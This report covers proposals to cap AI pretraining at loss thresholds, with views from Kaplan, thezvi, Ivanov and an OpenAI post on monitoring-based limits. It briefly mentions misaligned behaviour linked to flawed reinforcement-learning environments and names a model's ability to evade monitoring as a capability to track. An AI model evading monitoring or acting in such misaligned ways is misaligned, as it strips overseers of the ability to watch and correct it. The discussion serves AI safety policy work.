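Kaplan also warned that a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. And a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behavior. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

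thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the figures but noted that OpenAI's loss had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Companies also use different test texts and different ways of dividing text into fragments, which makes their scores hard to compare. The same post quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

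Even an imperfect limit on pretraining might give developers more time to prepare safeguards. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that models with downloadable weights had improved at 52% of the usual pace when their perplexity stayed the same, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If this held for the leading companies, a threshold nine months away would move to about 17 months away, and safeguards that take six months to build would probably be ready. Ivanov was unsure that the result would carry over, and companies that could no longer improve pretraining would presumably put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

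Kaplan proposed tracking three other things alongside loss: a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These relate more directly to the dangers than loss does, but a developer can measure the first two properly only once the model exists. The developer would therefore get a more complete warning but have less time to act on it.

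In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published November 30, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, endorsed shared limits and called for proof of adequate safeguards before a developer passes each one. They wanted the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. As Constantin noted, they did not say where to set it, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that did not.
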